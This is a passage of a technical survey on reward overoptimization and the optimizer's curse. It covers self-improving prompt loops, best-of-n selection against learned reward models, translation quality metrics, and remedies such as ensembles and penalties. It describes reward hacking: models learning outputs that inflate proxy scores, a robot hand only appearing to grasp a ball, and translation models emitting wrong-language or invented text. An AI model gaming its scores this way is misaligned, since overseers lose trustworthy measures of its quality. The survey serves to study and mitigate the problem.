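Some AI systems improve themselves by repeated selection. A model proposes changes to its own instructions, tests each version on a small set of questions and keeps a version that scores higher than the current one. Each round picks the highest of several noisy scores, so the winning score tends to overstate that version's quality, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Accepting only versions that beat the current score adds a second source of bias.

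*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) illustrates this with a single proposed change, so there is no choice among candidates. Suppose the change lowers true performance by *e*, and the test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of *e*. The measured effect is right on average, but the loop accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive, which requires an error greater than *e*. That happens about 16% of the time, and the average error is then 1.53*e*. An accepted change therefore looks like a gain of about 0.5*e* when it is actually a loss of *e*. If most proposals are slightly harmful and each round uses fresh test questions, a loop can report progress at every step while its true performance steadily falls.

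In Hu and Tang's experiments, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. Harmful proposals were common, and after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the model and task. In a study whose design the team fixed in advance, each rewriting loop chose among versions of the instructions using 16 to 256 questions, and the team measured true accuracy on 600 others. The final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On the banking queries, the score in loops with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

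Most such loops reuse the same questions in every round, so a version that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and a later version has to beat that score to replace it. In Hu and Tang's runs, later accepted changes overstated their gains by less than the theory for fresh questions predicts (5.2 points instead of 9.7 with 16 questions). The error in the final score still grew over the early rounds. Having to beat an inflated score may also block real improvements, but the experiments did not settle this.

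The same bias appeared in widely used tools that tune instructions automatically. One of them, GEPA, keeps the version with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation questions, its estimated improvement on the question-sorting task was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. When it started from an instruction that was already good, the estimated improvement was 25 points and the real gain was 1.6.

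Stricter acceptance rules did not produce better final versions in these experiments. Testing the starting and final versions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the bias in the reported gain on average, but a single estimate was still typically wrong by about 6 points. Hu and Tang calculate that detecting a true gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused questions.

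## How much damage does selecting against a learned score do in experiments, and what limits it?

In most experiments, choosing the output with the highest learned score improves true quality at first. With small reward models, quality often peaks and then falls as the number of outputs grows, and on one set of reasoning questions accuracy fell almost to zero. With stronger reward models, average accuracy has kept rising up to 8,192 outputs per question, although it fell on some individual problems. Several remedies limit the damage, but a team can find the right amount of selection only by checking the true quality of some outputs.

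### A large model in place of people

Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of many selected outputs, and paying people to judge them all is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense with a design that many later studies copied. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold model*, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.

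The team then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. These *proxies* correspond to an ordinary reward model, which also learns imperfectly from a limited number of comparisons. For each instruction, the team generated many answers, kept the one that a proxy scored highest and looked up its gold score. As the number of answers grew, the proxy's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

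Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which describes how far the selected outputs have moved from what the generator ordinarily produces. For each selected output, one takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, then averages the results. If selection changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If it always picks at random from the same tenth of the generator's outputs, each of those becomes ten times as likely, and the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

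Under best-of-*n*, an output at score percentile *u* becomes *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and the average works out as

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This grows slowly. It is 1.4 for ten outputs and only 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that the gain in gold score over a random output follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The α term is the gain from selection and the β term is the loss, which grows faster. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and has vanished at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment with up to 60,000 outputs.

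The harm from extra outputs depends on where the peak lies. The table applies the formula to two invented proxies, one whose gain peaks at 10 outputs and one whose gain peaks at 100.

| Outputs compared | KL divergence | Share of peak gain, peak at 10 | Share of peak gain, peak at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 100% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | −11% | 92% |
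| 10,000 | 8.2 | −101% | 74% |

With the better proxy, choosing from ten times the optimal number of outputs loses 8% of the peak gain. Choosing from a tenth of the optimal number loses more. Among 1,000 outputs, the one that scores highest on the weaker proxy is worse than one picked at random.

Selecting with larger proxies gave a higher peak gold score and a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The generator's size made less difference. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

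Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even when they far exceed the lengths it trained on and the extra length has stopped helping.

Training a generator to score well on the proxy produced the same rise and fall, but at much larger KL divergences, so KL divergence can't be used to compare selection with training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall, with GPT-4 as the judge, in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Many of the models allowed to move furthest from their starting point performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

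### How labelled comparisons limit selection

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* and tested it in a larger version of the same experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 user requests from a public site for comparing chatbots and paired the answers, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons.

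For each size of proxy, the team tested ten versions trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests and recorded the highest average gold score that each version reached at any *n*. The gain scales roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that selection is allowed to reach.

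The derivation treats the gold scores of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction *p* of the answers are relevant to any one request. Even with perfect knowledge of quality, a KL divergence of *K* can raise the average by at most σ√(2*K*). The labels impose a separate limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given request, and the labels carry no information about any other answer. The best of *m* normal draws is at most about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the mean, so the gain cannot exceed

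σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

If *p* is 1%, this limit is 3.3 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons, 3.9 for 100,000 and 4.5 for a million. Collecting a hundred times as many labels therefore raises the limit by just over a third.

The experiments support these diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The exact formula is less certain, because log *M* fitted almost as well, at 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, √log *M* fitted better than log *M* when the labels matched the gold scores exactly. When the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the √log *M* and log *M* curves were hard to tell apart for the smallest proxy.

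Aouad and colleagues advise selecting harder as the number of labelled comparisons, *M*, increases, with *K* growing like log(*pM*). Under best-of-*n*, *K* is close to log *n* − 1, so the number of outputs should grow in proportion to *pM*. A team can't calculate the right *n* from this rule because nobody knows *p* for a real generator. But if the team already knows its best *n* and collects more labels, *p* cancels out. For example, if choosing from 50 outputs worked best with 10,000 labelled comparisons, the rule suggests choosing from about 500 with 100,000.

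That figure is optimistic. The proofs show that some datasets allow a gain of the predicted size for *K* up to about log(*p*√*M*), but they don't establish what happens between log(*p*√*M*) and log(*pM*). For large *M*, this uncertainty changes the gain by a factor of at most √2. It affects *n* much more. If the lower limit is right, *n* would grow with √*M* instead of *M*, from 50 to about 160 in the example. The team's fits do not show which limit is right because they describe the height of the peak, not the number of outputs at which it occurs. A team with ten times as many labels could reasonably test values of *n* between three and ten times its old one.

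### Where accuracy falls and where it keeps rising

Experiments on mathematics don't need a gold model, because the answers can be checked. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each question and used a small reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

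In one of the team's examples, the reward model scored 1,000 answers to a problem about laundry. The highest-scoring answer was a long solution in numbered steps that reached the wrong result and left out the required final line. Missing final lines may partly explain the very low accuracy on BigBench-Hard, if the grading program could not find an answer in the text.

Yano and colleagues found a more favourable pattern with larger reward models. They had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. With each of four reward models, average accuracy rose by 3 to 6 percentage points between *n* = 32 and *n* = 8,192. Accuracy still fell in some combinations of dataset, generator and reward model. The team singled out some cases because they declined, so their losses are not typical. In those cases, accuracy fell from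 25% to 18% with one reward model and from 16–19% to 4–6% with the other three.

The strength of the reward model probably explains part of the difference. Two of the reward models that Yu and colleagues tested on GSM8K belong to the same series as three of Yano's, but they have 1 billion parameters or fewer, while Yano's three have 1.7 to 8 billion. With the smaller models, accuracy had already started to fall by 512 answers. The generators and problem sets also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

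Whether accuracy has started to fall also depends on how many answers the system generates. In 71% of Yano's cases, right answers scored higher on average but wrong answers' scores varied more. When scores are normally distributed, this combination eventually lowers accuracy. Yet average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 answers, so in many of these cases the decline must start only after more answers than a team would normally generate.

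In robot control experiments, researchers can set the size of the scorer's errors. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, had a control model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at each decision. A simulator predicted the result of each proposal and scored it for progress and safety. The team built errors into this simulator, such as misplacing objects by around 10 centimetres, then rescored the chosen movements in an accurate simulator.

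Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, going from 1 proposal to 75 with a flawed scorer raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate simulator raised it to 49.8%, so the flawed scorer delivered about half of the possible gain. The flawed scorer delivered a smaller part of the possible reduction in safety violations, cutting the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%, while the accurate simulator cut it to 4.5%.

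Results on some tasks got worse with more proposals. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, safe completions fell from five in ten runs with 5 proposals to one in ten with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked such examples because they declined, and ten runs are few, so luck may account for some of the drop. A second analysis is more convincing because it used the same saved proposals throughout. The team applied a rule that rejects every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe and then takes the remaining one with the best progress score. The rule picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when choosing among the first 5 proposals, and in 161 when choosing among all 75. All of these were false passes, which no rule based on the simulator's own predictions could have caught.

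An average can thus improve while selection does more harm on particular tasks, and that harm is not visible in the predicted score. On a task that involved placing a frying pan, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196 as the number of proposals increased from 5 to 75, while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

### Remedies and their costs

**Comparing fewer outputs** is the simplest remedy and saves compute, but it gives up the gains on tasks where the score still works. If Yano and colleagues had stopped at 32 answers everywhere, they would have lost the 3 to 6 points that further search added on average.

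One proposed remedy is to stop early only where the scores suggest trouble. After each new answer, a program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for that problem and treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers. If the other distribution is wider, the program estimates the number of answers beyond which wrong ones will start to get the top score, and stops once it has passed that number. The method needs no labels. With a planned maximum of 8,192 answers, it generated 21% to 32% fewer answers with almost no loss of overall accuracy. In the cases where accuracy declined, it recovered only about 30% to 45% of the accuracy lost since *n* = 32. The method relies on right answers scoring higher on average, which was false in 11% of cases.

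A common way to limit selection during training is to subtract from the learned score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, with no improvement at the same divergence, though they caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

**Averaging several reward models** reduces the errors they do not share. In the earlier example with normal errors, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs had a true quality of 1.8, compared with 2.5 if the score had no errors. Averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise the 1.8 to 2.3. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models raise it only to 2.0, and adding more barely helps. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, such as overrating long answers, which averaging does not remove.

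*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such combinations in Gao's gold-model design and found that they help. Yu and colleagues cite later work by Eisenstein and others in which combining reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A team that uses five reward models also has to train all five and run each one on every output.

**Penalising unfamiliar outputs** aims at the cause that Gao and colleagues considered most important. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers from the generator. The network predicts well for answers like those and badly for unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The final score is

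reward − *w* × prediction error,

where *w* sets the strength of the penalty. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any *n* and the second is the accuracy at *n* = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
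| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer would have worked better. This is surprising because familiarity doesn't directly measure whether an answer is right. It may be partly because the small network had learned what a properly formatted answer looks like, so the penalty removed answers that left out the final line.

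Training the network requires questions and generated answers but no labels, and running it takes about as much compute as running the reward model again. The strength of the penalty needs tuning. In a separate comparison on GSM8K with *n* = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. When the penalty is used for shortlisting, it will also push down any outputs that are unusual because they are excellent. This hardly matters for school mathematics, but it could matter a great deal in a search for new ideas.

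**Softer selection** picks an output at random, with probability proportional to exp(*b* × score), instead of always taking the top scorer. A larger *b* favours high scores more sharply. For scores of 3, 2.8 and 1 with *b* = 2, the chances are 59%, 40% and 1%. When other outputs score nearly as high, one with an inflated score wins less often than it would if the top scorer were always taken.

Khattar and colleagues tried four values of *b* with 75 proposals, and the best value differed for each kind of error. It raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated robot arm reacted too weakly to commands, from 47.8% to 52.2% when the arm reacted too strongly, and only from 44.5% to 45.8% when objects were misplaced. The team chose the best values from the same runs it used to report these improvements, so the optimizer's curse applies to these figures too. Soft selection doesn't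 save any computing, because the system still generates and scores all 75 proposals. A draw that is too soft also discards most of the information in the score.

The same team tried changing the score's weights on safety and progress. On one group of tasks near simulated people, with an arm that reacted too strongly, the new weights raised safe completion at 75 proposals from 70% under ordinary best-of-*n* to 86%. Across the 57 tasks that the team had not used for fitting, the new weights hardly changed results when the arm reacted too strongly and made them worse when it reacted too weakly.

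**Tuning on true labels** deals with the problem most directly. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, needs a set of outputs with both a score and a true quality rating. It converts each score to a percentile *u* and finds the *n* at which more selection stops helping, by solving

∫₀¹ *r*(*u*)(1 + *n* log *u*)*u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0,

where *r*(*u*) is the true quality at percentile *u*. The middle factor is positive above the percentile e^(−1/*n*) and negative below it. For *n* = 100, that percentile is the 99th. Increasing *n* moves weight from outputs below it to outputs above it, and the equation holds when the two effects on quality cancel.

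The method can also tune the sharpness of soft selection. In a test where the researchers reversed the ranking of the top 5% of outputs, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true quality than plain best-of-*n* when choosing among about 50 or more outputs. With trained proxies of 44 million parameters, tuning avoided the decline. Where a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was no selection.

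Solving the equation can find the wrong peak, because true quality may switch between rising and falling more than once as *n* grows. A team can avoid this by calculating the expected quality for every *n* it is considering, which takes no extra labels.

Labels are the main cost, and labeling a plain random sample is inefficient. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs comes from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, but a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about ten from that range. It makes more sense to label many more high-scoring outputs and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge or an expensive reward model could supply the true ratings. That is cheaper, but it tunes the system to that model's ratings, including its mistakes.

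### What a stand-in cannot show about people

A gold model lets researchers score millions of outputs and change one thing at a time, such as the number of labels. Tracing a curve out to 60,000 outputs per question with human judges would be too expensive. Researchers don't yet know how well such curves describe human judgments.

The rise and fall in quality also occurs when people rate the outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimised summaries against a reward model trained on human comparisons and then asked people to judge the results. The summaries first improved and then got worse. With enough optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

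Human labels are also less consistent than those of most gold models. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared reward models trained on labels from people, from GPT-4, and from simulated annotators with variation added to imitate human disagreement. Quality rose and then fell with the human labels and the varied simulated ones, but it did not fall with plain GPT-4 labels. Gao's labels were perfectly consistent and the gold score still fell, so inconsistent labels are not necessary for a decline. But a perfectly consistent gold model may make selection look safer than it would be with human labels. Adding random noise, as Aouad and colleagues did, only partly fixes this, because people's mistakes also follow patterns.

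Gao and colleagues note that reward models may have correlated errors. Their gold model and proxies shared the same basic design, so they may also share weaknesses. If the gold model and a proxy overrate the same kind of output, that output counts as a success in the experiment.

The most serious gap in gold-model experiments is that a gold score is correct by definition, whereas a person's rating can be wrong about what that person wants. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to satisfy its raters by only appearing to grasp a ball. Gold-model experiments measure only how far a proxy departs from its labels, so they miss this kind of error. If reviewers are impressed by the same long, orderly and wrong solutions that the reward model prefers, their ratings of a shortlist could keep rising after its true quality has started to fall.

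## Why do quality scores fail when there is no reference answer?

A score computed without a reference answer relies on features that usually accompany quality, such as fluency and a matching topic. It fails on outputs that have those features but are wrong. Such outputs may be rare among all those a generator produces, but picking the highest scorer from many candidates makes them more common among the outputs people see. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where this kind of selection has picked fluent Russian when the target language was Kazakh. The same method has also produced large gains that human raters confirmed, so these scores can be useful when the generator rarely makes the mistakes they fail to detect.

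### How a metric learns to score translations

Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a *reference*, usually a human translation. New text has no reference, so a system that decides which new translations reach human reviewers needs *quality estimation*, which scores a translation using only the translation and its source.

Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, describe a widely used model of this kind. It joins the source sentence and the translation into one text, and a multilingual language model turns that text into a list of numbers. A small network then turns the numbers into a score. The team first trained the model on about 657,000 translations in 24 language pairs that people had rated, using references as extra material. It then trained on rated translations without references. For the sentence score, training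 minimises

½(*y* − *ŷ*)²,

where *y* is the human rating and *ŷ* is the predicted one. The best prediction under this formula is the average rating of all the training examples that look alike to the model.

Suppose 95% of the fluent, on-topic translations in the training data are right. A model that checks only fluency and topic will give them all the same high score, including the 5% that are wrong. On similar data this score is correct on average, so an ordinary test will not reveal much of a problem. Training pushes the model to compare details with the source only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions on the training examples.

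The finished CometKiwi system ranked translations much as people did for some language pairs, but its rankings matched theirs only loosely for others. Its rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.87 from Romanian to English and 0.38 from English to Japanese. The improved models in *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) raised such correlations by up to 0.10.

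A metric can have the information it needs without a reference. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that the source should decide whether a translation preserves the meaning, and that comparing it with a reference only measures agreement between two translations. Some tests support this view. *ACES* (2022) contains pairs of translations in which one has a specific error, such as "August" for "November". In its hardest tests of names and numbers, the wrong translation is almost identical to the reference, while the right one is worded very differently. Among 33 metrics tested in *ACES* (2023), those that used no reference did as well as or better than those that used one, and CometKiwi was one of the two best.

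The larger problem is that the training data usually consist of valid machine translations and leave out invalid ones, as Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. When the team gave CometKiwi empty lines instead of translations, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 from English to German and 0.54 from German to English, compared with about 0.8 for a real translation system. For 8 of 550 German sentences, the empty line scored higher than the real translation. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would release a typical empty line in place of an English translation.

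The same team found that the same score can mean different things in different languages. Average human ratings in the training data ranged from 0.51 to 0.91 depending on the language pair, and a metric can learn these averages along with the signs of quality. When the team retrained COMET, a related metric that uses references, without the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German examples, its average score for the same German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A single threshold for all languages can therefore be stricter for some than for others. The software's numerical precision also affects scores. With 8-bit arithmetic, COMET's average score for German translations rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but it ranked only 39% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as people did, down from 89%.

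### Fluent text in the wrong language

CometKiwi takes a source text and a translation as input, but not the language the user wanted. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, discovered how much this matters while preparing material for an international translation evaluation. They needed good translations of 3,277 documents across 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human references. They used seven models to translate the documents, with 26 combinations of model and instructions. They scored every candidate without references and, in the first version, kept the one with the best average rank on two metrics, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi.

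A language-identification program flagged 154 of the selected documents as in the wrong language. Nine were Indonesian texts that the program had mistaken for Malay, which leaves 145 real errors, or 4.4% of all documents. Three target languages accounted for 131 of those errors.

| Language wanted | Selected documents in another language | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 63 of 198 | Ukrainian |
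| Kazakh | 54 of 198 | Russian |
| Armenian | 14 of 198 | Russian |

All three target languages have a neighbouring language with far more training data. For Kazakh and Armenian that language is Russian, though neither is closely related to it. A model can write fluent Russian more easily than fluent Kazakh, and a score that rewards fluency and meaning favours it for writing Russian instead.

Looking for agreement among candidates helped only partly. The team took the three best candidates for each document and kept the one most similar to the other two. This left 74 documents that really were in the wrong language, because when several candidates are in Russian, their similarity to one another makes one of them more likely to be kept.

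Checking the language directly worked better. The team put the scores for each document on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, and subtracted

3 × the program's confidence that the language is wrong.

A candidate that the program confidently identifies as Russian loses almost three standard deviations from its score. With the penalty, no flagged documents remained, but the same program applied the penalty and counted the errors, so any errors it missed were not counted. It also penalised correct Indonesian. Without the penalty, 162 flagged documents came back, yet MetricX's average estimate of quality improved slightly, so relying on that average would have favoured leaving the penalty out.

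Selection also lost quality for reasons other than wrong-language output. Human raters later scored the final selections from 0 to 100. Selected translations from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two points of the strongest systems in the evaluation, while those from a smaller, specialised translation model scored 14 to 17 points below those systems.

Zhou's team found the same difficulty with answers to a single question. Kanojia's three metrics agreed closely with one another across all candidates, but mainly because they all separated usable translations from broken ones. On an earlier set of human-rated translations, each metric picked the better of two candidates only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the best-rated translations, MetricX's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, and CometKiwi's only 0.07.

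### Copied text, wrong numbers and universal translations

The worst case for a score based on similar meaning is a translation that just copies the source text. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quality estimation model gives such a copy a perfect score. In another example from the paper, a model was supposed to translate an English sentence into Chinese. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase.

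Training a translation model to raise such a score makes these outputs more frequent, a case of the overoptimization described earlier. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a short Chinese phrase about drinking whisky. The correct English translation scored 2.84. A German translation scored 4.58, and an English one that continued with five invented rules for responsible drinking scored 5.60. Such errors were uncommon early in training, but the model learned to produce more of them because they scored well.

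He's team then rejected any translation in the wrong language or with an implausible length, which greatly reduced the problem. Liu's team added two checks to MetricX. A translation in the wrong language gets the lowest possible score, and the others gain points for matching the source word for word in meaning. If *P* is the share of the translation's words that have a counterpart in the source, and *R* is the share of the source's words that have one in the translation, the score for matching is

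2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Invented sentences lower *P* and omissions lower *R*. But a copied source word matches itself, so this check gave higher scores to text that mixed two languages. The language check often missed these mixtures, and the team had to add a second program to find them. Simple rules can block failures that somebody has already noticed, but they can also introduce new ones.

Wrong numbers are harder to notice because the rest of the sentence may be perfect. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for them with a selection method that a metric can control. The translation model generates 100 candidates, and the method keeps the one that is most similar to all the others on average, according to the metric:

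average score of *h* = (1/100) ∑ⱼ *u*(*x*, *h*, *h*ⱼ),

where *x* is the source, *h* is the candidate, *h*ⱼ is each candidate in turn, and *u* is the metric. Each candidate thus serves as a temporary reference for the rest.

When translations were chosen using BLEU or chrF++, 4.4% to 4.6% of the numbers in the source or the chosen translations were real mismatches, compared with 7.2% and 16.6% for two versions of COMET. In one chosen translation, a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970. In such cases, most candidates usually had the right number. A metric that compares overall meaning evidently treats two different years as nearly the same. Retraining COMET on examples with artificial errors reduced the problem but did not remove it.

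In the most extreme failure, a metric gives one sentence a high score as a translation of anything. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained an English–German model to raise its score on BLEURT, a learned metric that does use references. The model came to give the same clumsy German sentence, about a hotel's good location and helpful staff, as its translation of 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a nearly identical one for another 386. BLEURT scored the hotel sentence 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you."

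Yan's team traced the sentence to many similar hotel reviews in the translation data, which had also influenced BLEURT's training. Training with BARTScore, which scores a text by how likely a language model is to produce it, led to long repetitions of "Mallorca!". A learned metric can therefore fail even with a reference if it can give a high score without properly comparing the output with the reference.

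### Metric interference

When a metric has selected an output, its score for that output is no longer independent evidence. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this *metric interference* and extend the term to related metrics. They write the measured quality as

*q̂* = *M*(*x*, *h*(*x*; *M*′), *r*),

where *M* evaluates the output *h* for source *x*, *r* is the reference, and *M*′ is the metric that influenced the output. Interference occurs if *M*′ is the same as *M* or tends to make the same mistakes.

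Part of the inflation is the optimizer's curse, which an independent second metric would avoid. But two metrics trained on similar ratings, or built on the same language model, may overrate the same outputs. Yan's team found that scores from metrics built on the same language model were unusually strongly correlated.

Pombal's team tested this by having a translation model produce 20 candidates for each sentence and choosing among them with different metrics. These are the results from English to Chinese, where higher is better on every measure:

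| How the translation was chosen | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ordinary output | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| Selection by COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

Each metric showed a clear gain on its own selections, but the other two measures did not. In the other three language directions, COMET and BLEURT scores each rose on the other's selections, which may reflect shared errors rather than better translations. In individual sentences, selection by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selection by COMET did. After selection by COMET, COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences. For roughly a third, COMET scores rose and chrF scores did not. The team saw similar distortions when it compared COMET with human ratings.

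A training experiment by He and colleagues contains a more damaging example. For one model and a group of lower-resource languages, training on a reference-free relative of COMET raised the average COMET score from 71.2 to 73.6, which would have passed for an improvement if COMET had been the only metric. But BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4, and the outputs showed that the model was often writing in the wrong language.

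Pombal's remedy trains a model to predict one metric's score from the scores of many others, using translations that were not selected with that metric. When selection later inflates the metric's score, the predicted score replaces it. The predicted scores ranked translations more accurately than the original metric for most language pairs tested. The method cannot correct an error that all the metrics share, because the other scores contain the same error.

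### Gains that people confirmed, and references that are wrong

Disagreement between metrics doesn't show which one is right. A lower chrF score may mean that a translation got worse, or only that a better translation uses different words from the reference. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used human raters to judge translation quality. Five sizes of the same language model translated English into Japanese, and CometKiwi selected the candidate it scored highest out of 1,024 for each passage. Four bilingual raters then scored 50 translated passages per model size on a scale from 0 to 100.

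| Model size (parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Every model scored higher with 1,024 candidates than with 1, and the smaller models gained most. The human reference scored 73.5. In the wider experiment, BLEU and chrF++ had peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, so they did not reflect most of the improvement. True quality may also have peaked somewhere between 1 and 1,024 candidates, since there are no ratings in between, but heavy selection clearly did not ruin these translations.

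The pattern was different for Icelandic, in which the models were weaker. Scores on the learned metrics kept rising as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU and chrF++ scores fell substantially for all but the largest model. The team found translations that mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. Nobody rated the Icelandic translations by hand, but Kanojia's team found the same kind of failure for Kazakh and Belarusian. Reference-free selection is therefore safest where the generator is already competent, because few of its candidates contain errors that the metric misses.

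Paying for human references would only partly solve these problems. They would help to expose wrong-language text, but they also contain errors. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined professional error annotations from the annual WMT translation evaluations. Human references ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Across those years, the share of reference passages with at least one error ranged from 19% to 87%, depending on the language pair.

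Kim's team also replaced names in references with other names and checked whether translations then scored higher. MetricX's score went up in 23% of cases and chrF's in 98%. The chrF result is hard to interpret because its score rose by 43 points out of 100 on average, which changing a few names could not cause by itself. The altered references were probably also worded much more like the translations than the original references were. A more reliable result is that learned metrics often failed to penalise a reference in the wrong language. With MetricX, 14% of translations scored higher after the team replaced the reference with text in a third language.

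For a gate, the more practical use of references is to check a sample. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) does this for translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It combines several reference-free signals, including an LLM's scores and disagreement between translations, and calibrates them on a sample judged with the help of references.

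### Images and video

To build a no-reference metric for pictures, developers collect human ratings of photographs or video frames and train a network to predict those ratings. The metric's only input is the picture, so it can't distinguish a faint pattern that belongs to the scene from one that somebody added to raise the score.

Small changes can add up because a picture contains so many numbers. For a small change δ to a picture *x*, the score is roughly

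*S*(*x* + δ) ≈ *S*(*x*) + ∑ᵢ *g*ᵢδᵢ,

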